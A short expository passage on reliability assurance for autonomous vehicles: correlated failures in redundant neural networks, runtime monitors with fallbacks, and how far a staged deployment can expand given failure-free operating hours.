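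Redundancy allows each component a higher failure rate, but it relies on the components failing independently, as did the train design that Gleirscher and colleagues analyzed. For example, if two networks each fail on 1% of images, and all the failures occur on the hardest 2%, where each network independently fails half the time, both fail on 0.5% of images. That is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent across all images. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs were more reliable together than alone, but much less so than independence would imply. Measuring the joint failure rate also takes a very large number of tests.

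During operation, a monitor can limit the harm from failures that testing missed by rejecting a planned maneuver and switching to a simple fallback, although someone then has to estimate how often the monitor fails. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper also describes staged deployment, which starts with a small fleet and expands it as evidence accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a system that has run a million hours without failure has a 95% chance of running another 52,600 without one. To keep that 95% chance, the next stage could add only about 5% to the hours driven so far.
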